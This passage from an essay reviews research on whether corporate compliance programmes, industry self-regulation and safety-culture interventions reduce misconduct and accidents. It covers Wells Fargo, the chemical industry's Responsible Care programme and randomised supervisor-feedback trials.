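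The Justice Department has since become more lenient. Under a policy that its Criminal Division issued in May 2025, a company that reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs the damage can expect to avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. These include a criminal case within the previous five years over *similar* misconduct, a narrower test than Monaco's. The division also told prosecutors to require a monitor only when the benefits outweigh the costs, and the department ended some existing monitorships early. If prosecutors bring fewer cases as a result, the recorded rate of repeat offending will probably fall even if companies offend as often as before.

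### Companies with and without programmes

In 2002, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers directly tested the assumption behind the sentencing guidelines. They measured companies' adoption of almost all the measures the guidelines recommend and compared it over time with their violations of federal workplace-safety rules. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), reports that the programmes had no effect on violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about.

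McKendall and colleagues suspected that some companies were using their programmes to hide managers' involvement or to limit liability. Companies with bad records may also have had more reason to adopt programmes, which a correlation can't rule out. One strength of the study is that government inspectors recorded the violations. It also found more violations at companies whose profits were declining. In an earlier study of 80 industrial companies, *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), McKendall and John Wagner found more serious environmental violations in less profitable industries. Ethical climate was related to violations only in combination with other factors. Both findings on profits fit Rasmussen's view that cost pressure pushes people towards the limits of safe practice.

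Krawiec found only one other large study of this kind. M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between the two. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting their reputation had more violations. Mathews suggested that law-abiding companies might feel less need to mention it.

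Research on codes of conduct alone is more favourable. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, reviewed 79 studies.

| Result | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The code was effective | 35% |
| Weak benefit | 16% |
| No significant effect | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| The code did harm | 1% (one study) |

About half the studies therefore found some benefit, but they defined codes and success differently, so the results in the table can't be treated as answers to the same question. Krawiec points out that studies finding a benefit often asked people how they would handle an imaginary dilemma, or whether they thought codes mattered. She concedes that many of the studies that found no benefit have the same faults. In one study that tried to avoid these faults, Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. Most said the code had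 not changed their behaviour, and they couldn't give specific examples of when it had.

Some studies of whole programmes also report benefits. According to ECI's *State of Ethics in Large Companies*, which is based on an employee survey, large companies with effective programmes have half as many rule violations as those without. However, ECI promotes such programmes, and its figures depend on employees' own accounts. People who are happy at work may rate both their employer's programme and its conduct highly.

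Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2015), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, surveyed employees of an American bank before and after it introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour than before the training. They had also rated the bank's stated values as more important at first, but that change faded within the two years. If the training worked, it apparently didn't work by instilling values. The study had no comparison bank, so something else that changed during those two years may explain the improvement.

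Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash reviewed research on compliance programmes in *Compliance Management Systems* (2021). They concluded that companies with certain kinds of compliance system have fewer violations, but that the effects are modest and depend on managers' attitudes.

An average can also hide large differences between programmes, because many companies barely run theirs. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the 2,500 largest businesses in Australia about their programmes for complying with competition and consumer law. They judged that most companies' implementation was "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Lawyers told them that clients wanted a few training sessions and rarely paid for a thorough evaluation of how the business was run. Companies that had faced enforcement by the regulator did better. This decoupling of programmes from practice means that comparing companies with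 and without programmes mostly tests weak ones.

### Outside pressure, alone and in combination

If enforcement makes companies take their programmes more seriously, it might also reduce crime. For their Campbell Collaboration review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for every study of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate crime. The review doesn't cover internal programmes, but it is the best available evidence on what might make a company keep its promises.

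They averaged the results separately for different kinds of measure. Studies that compared two groups yield a difference measured in standard deviations, and studies that related two quantities yield a correlation. In both cases a positive number means less crime. These are their results for companies, from studies that made comparisons at one point in time:

| Measure | Studies averaged | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
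|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference of 0.02 | Borderline |
| Punishments | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Punishments | 5 | Difference of 0.20 | No |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 8 | Difference of 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 18 | Correlation of –0.06 | No |
| Several kinds combined | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

Regulation appears very effective in one set of studies and ineffective in the other. The combined measures gave a more consistent result, with a similar correlation (0.10) in five studies of individuals. In *What Works?*, a later article on the same project, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) drew on 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and again found no consistent effect from any single measure. They recommend combining several, which is consistent with Silbey's emphasis on outside enforcers.

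The evidence for combined measures is still weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies. None of the averages comes from studies that followed companies over time, so they can't show that the enforcement came before the good behaviour. Simpson and colleagues also found that older and less rigorous studies tended to report stronger effects, which suggests that better research might find an even smaller benefit.

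### Whether monitors help

Monitors put outside pressure on companies to keep their promises, but there is little evidence on whether monitored companies reoffend less, partly because of confidentiality. Veronica Root Martinez (2023) argues in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* that the government should publish what monitorships achieve, because outsiders cannot currently judge them. Comparing companies with and without monitors is also difficult because prosecutors require monitors at the companies they trust least, and those companies might reoffend more often even if every monitor did some good.

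Recent research often has to use a proxy for repeat offending. Bunks (2021) studied 37 enforcement actions in American health care and found that the companies' social-responsibility scores rose. The increase could reflect real reform, but a company can also raise its score by publishing better policies.

Australian regulators have used an arrangement similar to monitors, in which companies that settled with them had to pay for outside audits of their compliance programmes. Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, found that the audits were useful mainly because they made managers review and improve the programmes. She was more doubtful that the audits could assure the regulator that a programme worked.

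Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a randomised trial, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave some factories a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. Although pollution is easier to measure than honesty, the trial is a reason to worry about monitors whom the company nominates and pays.

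### Legal cover or bad measurement

Krawiec argues that companies often adopt compliance programmes because the law rewards them for it. As in Meyer and Rowan's theory, outsiders can see a programme more easily than its results. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the outward signs of a good programme, reduce its liability and keep breaking the law. Honest companies then have to pay for the same outward signs or risk harsher penalties.

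Her best examples come from employment law. In one case, a Tennessee state agency accused of sexual harassment won because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used and a two-hour training session. In another, employees of a supermarket chain had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company didn't know about the harassment because its policy named other people to complain to. Neither court needed evidence that the policy had reduced harassment.

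The argument is weaker for criminal law, where judges have given credit for a programme only 11 times in three decades. Companies may still believe that a programme protects them. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* describes how companies are persuaded that an expensive programme will keep investigators away, and cites an average cost of $3.5 million a year at multinationals. Krawiec says that most managers probably do want to prevent crime, and that she objects to a legal system that rewards programmes without evidence that they work.

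Hui Chen, who formerly advised the Justice Department on compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School reply that companies have measured their programmes so badly that nobody knows how well they work. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), they criticise companies for counting how many employees complete a course instead of checking whether employees behave differently afterwards. A company could, for example, train its sales offices in random order and compare suspicious payments at trained offices with those at offices still waiting. Soltes notes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2018) that managers themselves struggle to tell what their compliance spending achieves.

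For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes later contacted the reporting hotlines of about 250 companies and found that roughly one in five put some obstacle in the way of a report. A study that recorded only whether a company had a hotline would have missed this difference. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) measured how much employees used internal reporting systems. Companies with more use had fewer lawsuits later, and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years for each standard deviation of extra use. Better-run companies may simply inspire more reports, so this doesn't prove that hotlines prevent misconduct, but it does suggest that research on what companies have on paper misses relevant differences in how much employees use it.

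Chen and Soltes's point that compliance programmes are poorly measured is a good reply to anyone who says that programmes can't work. But measurements too poor to show that programmes fail also can't support a company's claim that its own programme works. After a scandal, the burden of proof is on the company, because it is asking others to believe that claim.

### Wells Fargo

These problems combined at the bank Wells Fargo. For years it pushed branch employees to sell each household as many as eight products, and many employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had an ethics code and a hotline, and between 2011 and 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 people for such misconduct, but it kept the targets. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles, and it later raised its estimate of potentially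 unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million.

Wells Fargo's chief executive resigned after the false-accounts scandal. His successor, Tim Sloan, promised to rebuild trust and change the culture, and the bank abolished its product sales targets. An investigation for the board, published in April 2017, found that the causes were the sales culture and a decentralised structure that gave risk managers at head office too little power over the branches. Abolishing the targets was a structural change that removed the main reason to open false accounts, and no scandal of that kind and size has come to light at the bank since. The change did much less to address problems elsewhere in the company.

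In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The cap would last until the bank improved its governance and risk management and an outside reviewer had checked the work. Unlike a one-time fine, the cap kept costing Wells Fargo money as long as the work was unfinished.

Large penalties followed all the same.

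| Date | Penalty | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | $1 billion | Unnecessary car insurance and improper mortgage fees |
| February 2020 | $3 billion, with a deferred prosecution agreement | The false accounts and other sales abuses, up to 2016 |
| September 2021 | $250 million | Failure to fix problems in helping struggling mortgage borrowers, in breach of a 2018 order |
| December 2022 | $3.7 billion, including $2 billion for customers | Mishandled car loans, mortgages and bank accounts |

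Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal consumer-finance regulator, called the bank a repeat offender. But the number of penalties in the table is a misleading measure of repeat offending, because the 2018 and 2020 penalties were mostly for conduct that began before the bank promised to reform. The 2021 penalty is much better evidence of a broken promise, because the bank hadn't completed specific repairs that regulators had ordered. Some of the conduct behind the 2022 penalty also continued long after 2016.

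The cap didn't produce quick results either. In March 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that regulators had repeatedly found the bank's reform plans inadequate. Sloan had left the year before. His successor, Charles Scharf, replaced much of the senior management and centralised control of risk, and the bank says it added about 10,000 people to its risk and control teams. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, but at that point kept other parts of its 2018 order in force.

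Scharf's reforms may owe as much to the new management as to the cap, and we cannot know how the bank would have changed without it. But unlike the 2016 fines and Sloan's promise, the cap restricted the bank's growth until the Federal Reserve, rather than the bank's own leaders, judged the reform finished.

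## Comparisons across whole industries

Wells Fargo is only one company. Researchers who follow hundreds of firms in one industry have more evidence, because they can compare firms that make a commitment with firms that don't.

Firms choose whether to join a safety or environmental programme, and those that join differ from those that stay out. A useful programme can look harmful if companies with bad records join to repair their reputations, because its members had more accidents to begin with, while a useless one can look good if it attracts well-run companies that already meet the standard. Economists call this problem self-selection, and much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they handle it.

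### The chemical industry's promise after Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. In the United States, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

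*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members promised to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergencies, transport and the use of products. The codes listed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

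Such a programme could still change conduct by embarrassing executives of lagging companies in front of their peers, helping engineers learn better methods from one another, or leading managers to care more about the people living near their plants. King and Lenox compared these possibilities with a simpler one, that companies would join to improve their reputation and then do very little.

### What happened to pollution

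King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and measured how clean the plant was by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

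Members of Responsible Care polluted more than non-members of the same size in the same business, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox then allowed for self-selection by comparing each firm with its own record in other years, which removes any permanent difference between firms. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But only firms that joined or left during the period can affect this estimate, and there were few of them. The sample had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

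Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme also improved the firms that the researchers used for comparison, and its benefit was larger than they measured. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), however, Lenox attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

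Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tackled self-selection more directly. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a plant more likely to belong to a member company but have no other effect on that plant's pollution. One was the situation of the company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there.

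To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60 per cent of plants whose sister plants face such pressure are members, compared with 20 per cent of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 4 per cent more. If membership is the only reason for the difference in pollution, 40 percentage points of extra membership produced 4 per cent more pollution, so membership raises a plant's pollution by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 per cent. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey also leads Dow to install cleaner equipment in Louisiana, and dividing by 0.4 makes any such error two and a half times as large.

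Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants in Responsible Care emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so membership offset about four years of reductions.

The published paper's estimate of a 15.1 per cent rise in pollution is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, an earlier version by the same two economists that covered fewer plants, found no significant effect on pollution per employee, with a margin of error from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Because the estimate changed so much with the sample and method, it is a poor guide to how much harm Responsible Care did, or whether it did any. But neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

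### What happened to accidents

The same two economists then studied accidents and reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which companies must report to the federal workplace-safety regulator.

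In the raw figures, members' plants had more serious accidents, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants also differed in size and in how hazardous their work was. To allow for unobserved differences, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of "hazardous air pollutants". Federal law required companies to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined, so those with a high share had less to lose by joining. In their presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, they argue that the share shouldn't affect accidents except through membership, because removing chemicals from waste air is a different job from preventing a build-up of pressure.

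The presentation gives these estimates for member plants:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without Responsible Care | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | –2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents, and those involving breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | –5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | –0.60 |

There are good reasons to doubt the estimated fall of 2.99, a 69 per cent reduction that would make Responsible Care one of the most successful voluntary safety programmes anyone has measured. Without the programme, the model predicts 6.70 accidents of the kind in the second row but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the second row is a subset of the first. The model also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually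 had. Only the first two differences are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level, which a programme with no effect would reach one time in ten.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method that pairs each member plant with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics. They estimated that membership reduced accidents from 2.25 to 1.59 per 100 plants a year, or by roughly 30 per cent. Pairing can't account for differences the researchers didn't record, such as how good the managers were before their plants joined. Still, both methods indicate that membership reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate would be a valuable result if it is right. These results are also some of the only statistical evidence that a voluntary commitment reduced process-safety accidents rather than everyday injuries.

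### Why the two results might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies kept their promise to reduce accidents but broke their promise to cut pollution because reducing accidents was less expensive. Accidents cost a company money in compensation and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by being more attentive. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports, explain themselves to their peers at regional meetings and have their plants audit themselves. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying new equipment, and a company gains little from reducing emissions that the law allows.

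This is plausible, and it fits Rasmussen's view that cost pressure weakens good intentions. It also means that the accident result depends on inspections, lawsuits and insurers having already made accidents expensive. The two economists recommend programmes like this one as a complement to regulation.

Measurement may also explain part of the difference. Companies report their own emissions, which are easier to misreport than deaths. King and Lenox point out that members may have reported more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

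The programme also benefited its members, whatever happened at their own plants, by reducing the harm they suffered from accidents at other chemical companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm grew after Bhopal and shrank once the industry had set up its programme. The reduction may also have removed some of the pressure that led the companies to make their promise.

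### Adding outside certification

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed "informed outsiders" who could check on companies and penalise them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. The association moved partway towards this by replacing the codes with a management system and, from 2005, requiring every member to have an outside auditor certify that it was following the system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists outside checks among the features of successful programmes and cites a government report that gave his research with Lenox some credit for the change.

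The 2005 rule changed the requirements only for members, so researchers can compare how member plants and other plants changed over the same years. This comparison accounts for any lasting difference between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the rule.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that third-party certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found the same in a larger sample of 1,460 plants, even after allowing for self-selection. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and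 found no discernible effect on emissions, on average.

These results are evidence against the view that outside checking is what's missing, though the result on accidents is weaker than it sounds. If 400 certified plants kept having serious accidents at the earlier rate of 1.59 per 100 plants a year, they would have about 38 in six years. If certification prevented a quarter of these, they would have about 29. Two six-year periods can easily differ by that much through chance, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

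The auditors checked whether a company had the required management system, not whether it had cut its emissions or repaired its pressure valves. Esso's gas plant at Longford had passed an assessment of its management system a few months before it exploded. The companies also hired the auditors themselves. In Gujarat, the same arrangement produced many false reports until researchers changed who paid the auditors.

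### Certification to a safety standard

Evidence is more encouraging for OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 replaced in 2018. Like Responsible Care, it required organisations to put certain procedures in place but didn't set a maximum number of injuries. A workplace had to pass an outside audit to be certified.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, matched confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies to the US government's injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that were later certified to a safety management standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than similar workplaces that weren't, so part of their good record was self-selection. Their injury and illness records improved further after certification. BSI,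 a standards body with a financial interest because it sells certification, puts the improvement at 20 per cent.

A reduction of a fifth is worthwhile, and the researchers' data are much better than most in this field. But the certificates weren't assigned at random. A new manager who is determined to reduce injuries might apply for certification in the same year as she replaces old machinery and hires more safety staff, and the certificate would then appear to have caused the whole reduction. The study also covers only everyday injuries and illnesses, so it can't show whether a certified refinery is less likely to explode.

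*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) looked at 211 listed American manufacturers and also found that safety improved more than expected after certification, as did sales growth, productivity and profits. The gains were larger at companies whose operations were more complex and tightly coupled, the two properties that Perrow thought good management could not overcome. This is only weak evidence against him, since most manufacturers are nothing like a nuclear plant. The breadth of the gains is also a little suspicious. A safety certificate could perhaps raise sales, but when a company improves at everything at once, the cause may just be better managers.

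The results for Responsible Care and OHSAS 18001 probably differ partly because of who joined. Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, whether or not their managers cared about the codes, while workplaces applied for OHSAS 18001 voluntarily.

### Which promises companies keep

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, is closer to the subject of culture-change commitments. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that uses this policy in effect promises to police itself. Short and Toffel studied factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when those promises led to better compliance.

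Factories were more likely to follow through on their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first of these findings supports Silbey's argument that promises need outside enforcers. The second complicates it, because close inspection seems to have helped while direct threats did not. Short and Toffel argue that a company that promises freely is more likely to mean it, whereas one under threat promises in order to make the threat go away. Self-selection could also explain the result, because the factories that volunteered may have been keener from the start, in which case the lack of a threat only shows which factories were keen.

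Either way, the findings suggest that companies are less likely to keep promises they make after a disaster. A company in that position usually has a poor record and faces prosecutors, regulators or Congress, so it belongs to the groups that were least likely to follow through. However, it also tends to get more inspections.

### "Zero accident" targets

Many large British construction companies have declared a goal of zero accidents, much as BP did before Texas City. Supporters say that any other number would mean planning for some workers to get hurt. Critics say that nobody believes in zero, and that the target encourages people to hide minor injuries to protect the record.

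Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, tried to check whether declaring a zero-accident policy made any difference. They compared four years of accident data from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, for large contractors with and without such policies. People working for companies with a zero policy seemed slightly more likely to have a fatal or life-changing accident. Sherratt and Dainty called this a possible "zero paradox" and urged caution about it.

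The caution is necessary because deaths and major accidents at a few dozen companies are rare enough for chance to produce a gap of this kind. If two groups of contractors each had an expected 10 deaths over four years, their totals would still differ by 5 or more about three times in ten. Sherratt and Dainty also had no way to account for self-selection. Contractors that build tunnels and high-rise towers may be more likely to adopt a zero target, perhaps because their clients demand one, and they would have serious accidents more often whether or not they adopted one.

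Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently*, a commentary that defends zero targets, similarly objects that the researchers couldn't rule out other causes without visiting sites and auditing how each company actually worked, which they were unable to do. It also mentions a safety director at a major contractor who described his company's version of zero harm as "window dressing for clients" while the company concentrated on the major risks. Neucom takes the remark to mean that zero harm was separate from the control of major risks at this company. If so, the slogan probably neither caused nor prevented fatal accidents there.

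The study therefore doesn't show that zero targets cause deaths, but it is more useful as a check on the claim that they save lives. Companies have made that claim for years, and this first attempt to find the benefit in national accident data found none.

### Whether organisations learn from failure

Other researchers studied what happens to organisations after they fail, rather than the effects of programmes. Self-selection matters less here because organisations don't choose to have failures such as rocket explosions.

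Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), they found that past failures improved an organisation's later launches more than past successes did, and that the organisation lost the lessons of failure more slowly than those of success. If that is right, a disaster could make an organisation safer for some time, whether or not its leaders promise to change its culture.

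But the usual way of measuring learning from failure may be faulty. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder simulated organisations that never learn. They then applied the standard method, which relates the chance of success to the number of earlier failures, and still got strong, statistically significant evidence of learning.

Comparing each organisation with its own past can make failure look like a great teacher and success seem to breed complacency, even when the changes are only regression to the mean. Imagine 400 organisations that each launch two rockets, with a 50 per cent chance of failure on every launch. About 200 fail the first time, and about 100 of those fail again, so this group's failure rate drops from 100 per cent to 50. Of the 200 that succeed the first time, about 100 fail the second time, so their failure rate rises from zero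 to 50 per cent.

Bennett and Snyder then designed methods that avoid the problem and applied them to liver transplants. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure. This doesn't refute Madsen and Desai, because surgeons and rocket engineers may learn differently. But Madsen and Desai's result needs to be repeated with a better method before anyone relies on it, and other studies that count past failures the same way are somewhat suspect too.

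*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, examines which failures American airlines learn most from. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose earlier troubles were all alike. Haunschild and Sullivan think that people tend to settle for a simple explanation, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar events, but have to look deeper when the events differ. The benefit appeared mainly at specialised airlines. Airlines with a broad range of operations seemed to learn more from other companies' accidents and from improvements in technology.

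Learning about one hazard can also lead organisations to neglect others. *Driven to Distraction*, a study in *Organization Science*, reports that after a failure caused by human error, organisations have fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The proposed explanation is that organisations have limited attention and give too much of it to human error. A company that responds to an accident by retraining its operators might therefore prevent another accident caused by human error but make accidents from other causes more likely.

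### Voluntary and ordered recalls

One of the best arguments for internal commitment comes from car recalls. When a car has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer can recall it voluntarily or wait until the government orders it to. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) used recalls in the United States from 1966 to 1999 to test whether companies learned more from voluntary recalls or from ordered ones.

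Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from ordered ones. Carmakers that had made more voluntary recalls went on to have fewer ordered recalls, while experience of ordered recalls did less to reduce that number. Haunschild and Rhee attribute the difference partly to shallower analysis after an order. People who choose to act may analyse a problem more thoroughly and feel more committed to fixing it, while people acting under orders may become defensive and do the minimum. The opposite result was also plausible, because an outside order may shock a complacent company into changing.

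This supports commitments that come from within, and it agrees with Short and Toffel's finding about threats. But Haunschild and Rhee measured learning by the fall in later *ordered* recalls. A company that habitually recalls cars early would leave the government fewer recalls to order, even if its cars had just as many defects. Drivers would still benefit from faster repairs to dangerous cars, but the company would have learned to respond to defects rather than prevent them. Carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may also have been more conscientious all along.

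Carmakers that recall cars "voluntarily" also know that the government can force them to. The study compares companies that acted before an order with companies that waited for one, and the regulator had the power to order a recall in both cases.

### Drug companies that drifted back

Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler later examined how long the lessons last. Their study, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), covers 146 pharmaceutical companies between 1997 and 2004. They found that companies alternate between learning and forgetting, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated an organisation as one that either learns or doesn't.

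*After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a company focused more on safety after a serious error with one of its drugs. It ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about their results, while giving less attention to other aims, such as efficiency and new products. As time passed without another serious error, those aims seemed urgent again, journalists and the public lost interest, and managers came to believe they had solved the problem. The company then eased off on safety. The data cover only eight years, so this change took years rather than decades.

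This is a version of Rasmussen's drift, but the evidence here includes companies that didn't end in disaster. Haunschild and her colleagues also explain why the pressure comes back, which Rasmussen's theory does not. Even if a company promises to change after an error, attention to safety still takes away from its other work, so the more it focuses on safety, the more neglected work it has to catch up on when the alarm fades.

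The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), a press release for the 30th anniversary of the Challenger accident, extends the finding to organisations in all industries, including NASA and BP. The data come only from drug companies, and clinical trials and publications measure a company's attention to safety, not how many patients its drugs harm. But the pattern at NASA was much the same, and budget cuts there took about a decade to undo much of what the agency changed after Challenger.

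## Controlled trials of culture and leadership programmes

Industry comparisons are always subject to some self-selection. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random which teams take part in a programme. They have mostly done so with supervisors and hospital wards, where injuries and mistakes happen often enough to be counted within a few months.

### Telling supervisors what their crews hear

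Zohar's theory holds that workers learn from their supervisor how much safety matters. If so, changing what supervisors talk about should make work safer. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested this in 36 work groups at one company. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their most recent conversation with their supervisor. In half the groups, the supervisor received a weekly report on how often these conversations had dealt with safety. The section managers above them saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority.

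Zohar and Luria (2003) report in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that the share of conversations involving safety rose from 9 per cent to about 58 per cent in the groups with feedback. Minor injuries fell significantly in these groups, and workers rated the safety climate higher. These measures did not change in the other 18 groups.

This is good evidence that changing what supervisors do can reduce everyday injuries. It is weaker evidence about the effect of appeals to attitudes, because the programme also gave managers a weekly measure of each supervisor's conduct and had them act on it.

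In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) tried a cheaper version at a metalworking company with 364 workers in 26 teams. A random-number generator picked 13 supervisors to receive feedback. Students phoned seven to nine workers in every team at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last spoke. A graduate student with about an hour's training then showed each of the 13 supervisors a bar chart of the answers. The supervisor chose a target for the next chart, and the student gave no advice on how to reach it. Each supervisor had two of these 30-to-45-minute sessions, six weeks apart.

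| Average score, before and after | 13 teams with feedback | 13 teams without |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the supervisor's talk (1 to 3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the supervisor's talk (1 to 3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Safety climate survey (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Workers' own account of how safely they work (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
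| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most convincing of these results. Two outside consultants, who didn't know which supervisors had received feedback, toured the plant and rated how well each team had protected itself against hazards such as fire, electricity and moving loads. The climate survey is weaker evidence, because workers were answering questions about the supervisors whose behaviour the programme had just changed.

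An improvement of almost two points out of ten is remarkable for about an hour and a half of each supervisor's time. But the consultants scored only hazards that the teams controlled. Zohar and Polachek had removed risks that depended on senior managers from the checklist before the trial, so the trial couldn't detect whether anyone had replaced a worn-out machine. It didn't count injuries either. When one supervisor refused to take part because he was about to retire, the researchers moved his team to the comparison group and drew a replacement, so not every assignment was random. They also report average scores of about 0.8 for talk about teamwork, but don't explain how an average could fall below the scale's lowest score of 1.

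Supervisors who got feedback talked much less about speed, and their crews reported a lighter workload. The researchers did not report whether output changed. If output fell, managers would have a reason to let the new habits lapse. The researchers had planned a survey a year later that might have shown whether the habits lasted, but they had to cancel it when the company changed owners. Casual conversations with participants suggested that the effect had lasted for at least some of them.

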